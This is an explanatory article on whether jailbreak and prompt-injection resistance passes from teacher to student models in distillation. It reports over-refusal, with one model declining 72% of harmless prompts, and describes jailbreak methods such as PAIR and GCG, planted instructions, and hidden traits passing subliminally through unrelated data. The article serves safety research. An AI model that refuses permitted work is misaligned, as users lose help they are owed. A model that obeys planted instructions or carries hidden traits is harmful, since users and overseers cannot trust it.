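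In the earlier comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter students, RealSafe-R1 had the lowest average attack success rate, at 1.6%. Much of that low rate probably comes from excessive caution, because the model also refuses 72% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

The likely cause is that all 15,000 training prompts called for a refusal. STAR-1's prompts were all harmful too, and its students also refused too often. The STAR-1 team had GPT-4o write harmless requests resembling the harmful ones, then added them to the training data with helpful responses from R1. In two students, the average share of harmless prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

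More data did not make up for less careful selection. After training on all 40,000 safety reasoning examples in SafeChain, an older dataset, the 7-billion-parameter student gave safe responses 70.6% of the time. Training on a random 1,000 of those examples resulted in 67.1% safe responses, compared with 93.3% for STAR-1's 1,000 examples.

Including the reasoning helps some students but not others. The smallest R1 student's share of safe responses fell from 90.3% to 54.1% when STAR-1 trained it on the final responses alone. But ordinary instruction-tuned models did slightly better without the reasoning. Llama-3.1 8B reached 97.7% after training on responses alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included. The examples may work best when they resemble what the student already writes, as Chen and colleagues also found when they trained models against prompt injection.

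### Students that outdo their teacher

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, used far more everyday instructions, combining 52,000 of them with 520 harmful ones, so only 1% of the examples concerned safety. Their teacher was the 70-billion-parameter R1 student, which was easy to manipulate in Li and colleagues' tests. They told it to label each step of its reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking, and a separate safety classifier then corrected the labels. The students were six ordinary models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

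| Attack | Teacher's ASR | Students' average ASR before | Students' average ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by another model (PAIR) | 17% | 52% | 3% |
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 17% | 61% | 1% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 28% | 71% | 12% |

The students became more resistant than their teacher, so a teacher with weak defences can still produce useful examples if it is prompted to behave carefully and something else checks the results. Labelling the reasoning also helped. Training the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on reasoning without labels reduced the attack success rate of handwritten jailbreaks only from 92% to 82%. Adding labels reduced it to 49%, and also rewarding the model specifically for choosing the right label reduced it to 37%.

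The Qwen and Mistral students answered harmless prompts about as often as before, but the Llama and Vicuna students refused more of them. Zhu and colleagues report that general ability did not decline, but give no benchmark scores for it. The attacks in the table were developed on other models, so these results are little evidence of how well a student would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

Choosing a safer teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven reasoning teachers with six students. Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful responses, but their students were not consistently safer. Weak teachers reduced their students' general ability more. When a 14-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on general tests fell by roughly half.

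After distillation, the students kept some of the unsafe behaviour of their starting models. Many prompts that drew an unsafe response also drew safe ones in more than half of eight tries. On unsafe responses, the student's word probabilities and hidden states were closer to those of its starting model. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to filter responses, generating eight and keeping the one whose hidden state was least like the starting model's. This reduced attack success rates by about 28 to 35%, but scores on two general tests fell by 8 and 11%.

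### When a teacher's safe answers made students less safe

*Reasoning-to-Defend* and the two R1 studies all improved resistance to jailbreaks. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested the simplest version of the proposal, in which students copy only the teacher's final answers, and found that it reduced resistance.

The researchers gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained three student models on its answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts.

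They then repeated the training using only simple refusals, meaning answers that directly declined. The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer and the accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals | Mathematics before | After all answers | After simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
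| Llama-3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Repeated runs confirmed the harm to Gemma and Qwen, which averaged 19.7% and 8.6%. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, and its rate fell slightly in three of its four runs. But Llama also gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in those runs, so the lower rate doesn't mean it became safer.

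The damage also occurred in larger models. Unsafe answers rose from 4.8% to 11.6% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 3.2% to 11.6% in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. LoRA, the fine-tuning method, was not the cause, since training all of the small Gemma model's parameters also raised its rate of unsafe answers, to 19.8%.

The researchers suspect that much of the harm came from "boundary" answers, which are safe but discuss a dangerous or offensive subject at length. For instance, when asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, o1-mini wrote a careful reply that put his policies in the context of his crimes. The student trained on such replies listed his ideas. It had apparently learned to engage with the question without learning the judgement that made engaging acceptable. A language model classified 33.1% of the teacher's answers as boundary cases and 57.2% as simple refusals.

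Training on simple refusals reversed the harm in Llama and Qwen, which became safer than before any distillation. This suggests that a safe answer isn't necessarily a good training example, and that developers have to consider what a weaker model will learn from it.

But the experiment doesn't show that the boundary answers were responsible. Removing them also shrank the dataset from 28,190 examples to 16,115, and there was no comparison with a random set of the same size. The experiment also removed the remaining 9.7% of answers, some of which complied with the harmful request and might have done more damage than the boundary cases. The tests contained no harmless prompts, so a student that had learned to refuse everything would have scored perfectly.

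Two results remain unexplained. After training on only refusals, the small Gemma model still gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as before. All three students also lost 4 to 9 points in mathematics with either dataset. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. They also suggest that students copied the surface of the teacher's answers because they never saw the reasoning behind them. Missing reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary models in the STAR-1 study became safer after training on responses alone. Those responses had passed a strict filter, while the multilingual study used everything o1-mini wrote.

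### Why a student may need to face attacks

Research on image recognition offers an older and cleaner test of whether robustness passes from teacher to student. An attacker changes an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify it. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained a small network in several ways and measured how many attacked images each version still classified correctly.

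| Teacher | Teacher's score | Images used to train the student | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | Unaltered | 0% |
| Robust | 44.5% | Unaltered | 38.2% |
| Robust, about four times as large | 45.8% | Unaltered | 5.5% |
| None (adversarial training) | – | Attacked | 46.9% |
| Ordinary | 0% | Attacked | 44.6% |
| Robust | 44.5% | Attacked | 50.2% |

When distillation used unaltered images, the teacher's own robustness didn't predict how much the student would gain. The two robust teachers were almost equally hard to fool, but one passed on most of its robustness and the other very little. The second teacher's student classified 92.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.4% for the teacher, so a developer who checked only ordinary performance would have judged the distillation a success.

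The remedy was to attack the student throughout its training. For each image *x*, the program finds the small change δ that most misleads the current student. It then minimises

KL(*S*(*x* + δ), *T*(*x*)),

where *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities and KL measures the difference between them. The student has to give the same answer for the attacked image as the teacher gives for the original. The student in the last row ended up more robust than its teacher, and more robust than a network of the same design that had adversarial training without a teacher.

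Training on attacked images helped the student more than having a robust teacher did. A student trained on attacked images scored 44.6% even with a teacher that failed on every attacked image, while a student trained on unaltered images with the better of the two robust teachers scored 38.2%. The attacks also had to target the student. Adding images that attacked the teacher only raised the score from 38.2% to 38.3%.

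Training time weakens the case for distilling safety to save compute. Ordinary distillation took 5.1 hours on the researchers' hardware, but distillation with attacks took 41.1 hours, as long as adversarial training from scratch. A faster version took about 5 hours and scored 37.1%, compared with 21.7% for ordinary distillation from the same teacher, so distillation can still save some time. Researchers are still refining these methods for images, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

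A version for language models would plant an instruction in the student's input and train the student to match the teacher's response to the same input without the instruction. An attacking model such as GPT-Red could write the planted text, provided it attacked the student as well as the teacher. The comparison with images is limited because a pixel attack must stay within a fixed bound, while an attacker can write anything in an email. The method also suits prompt injection better than harmful requests, which have no clean version of the task for the teacher to perform.

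### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning can pass a preference for cats from one model to another through number sequences, so it seems to offer a way to train resistance without examples of attacks. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and found it even after filtering out everything except the numbers. If resistance spread in the same way, a resistant teacher model could pass it on through any data.

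Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share, and a simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and learning the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount *d*. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce its squared error against the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by

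η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by *d*. The result is η|*Jd*|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

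Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared starting point matters in small open models. They varied what the teacher and student had in common and counted the training runs in which the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
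|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is usually weak without one. In other work, too, the effect is most consistent within one model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can cross between models when the training prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

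Researchers only partly understand how the numbers carry a preference. In the smaller models, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and 40 to 92% of the transfer remained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a single direction in its hidden states that matches the teacher's bias. It does not settle why some traits transfer and others don't.

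Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* found that it disappeared when training changed all of a model's parameters, but Tang and colleagues produced it with that kind of training. The LoRA study also found that the preference usually faded when the prompt changed. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the developer's message used in training, but 12.9% with an empty message, slightly above its starting rate of 8.9%.

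These experiments mostly concern preferences for animals, and none tests resistance to manipulation. A developer who wants a cheaper student usually needs a smaller one, which can't share all of its teacher's starting parameters. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely way to pass on safety. It matters more as a risk, because an unwanted trait could pass through harmless-looking data when a developer distils one version of a model into another of the same size.

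The developer may not know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) suggests having the teacher generate several different datasets and training a copy of the same model on each. The changes from learning each task vary between copies, but the change that carries a hidden trait is small and nearly identical in all of them, so it is possible to find.

### Copies made without permission

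A company can also train on another developer's model without the developer's consent. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American developers' terms. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but call these campaigns the core of the six companies' development strategy. Even if the accusation is right, distillation may be only one of several reasons for the companies' progress.

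Anthropic has argued that copies made this way lose the original's safeguards, and it is plausible that the safeguards don't transfer. The agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning and specialised skills, and a dataset collected for that purpose may not contain any responses to attacks. The copying company also starts from its own model, so it can't count on safety passing subliminally. But "lose" is misleading, because the company's model never had those safeguards, and whether it ends up safe depends on what else the company does.

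The US government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models seem to support Anthropic's argument. CAISI found that agents built on these models were much more likely than agents built on American models to follow planted instructions. However, neither the argument nor the tests isolate the effect of distillation. Anthropic's argument is a prediction about what the training data leaves out, and CAISI compared finished models from different developers, which differ in pretraining, size and safety training as well as in any use of another company's outputs.

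R1's weakness may instead come from DeepSeek's own training choices. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) attributes it to a lack of extensive safety training and reports some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models' outputs for both models. If so, something else must explain the difference in safety, unless R1 depended on those outputs much more than V3 did. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates R1's safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

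Some later models from the accused companies have resisted known attacks. In Reflection's test with one fixed attack, no attempt succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was the most resistant of the eight models that Dong and colleagues tested. If these companies did distil American models, that did not prevent this resistance.

A controlled test would train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with the American model's responses and one with responses from another source. Both would then get the same safety training, or none, and be tested against the same adaptive attacks.

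### Testing the student

A developer can't infer a student model's resistance to manipulation from its teacher's, so they need to test the student separately. They should first compare the student with its starting model, because distillation can remove resistance that model already had. Comparing the student with a control trained on the same prompts, but without the teacher's safety examples, would show what those examples added.

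Tests of refusal need both harmful prompts and similar harmless ones, with results reported for both kinds. On unsafe prompts alone, the RealSafe-R1 student with 7 billion parameters looks better than the one with 32 billion. Each prompt also needs several tries, since a student that responds unsafely 20% of the time will usually pass a single try.

The attacks should include some developed against the student, since its weak points may differ from the teacher's. They should also cover the languages, prompt formats and developer messages that the student will encounter in use, because safety training may not carry over to them.

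If the student will work as an agent, the developer also has to test it with tools and planted instructions. The studies that trained students on safety reasoning tested them only on harmful requests and jailbreaks. A student could score perfectly on those tests and still follow an instruction on a web page to forward a user's email.
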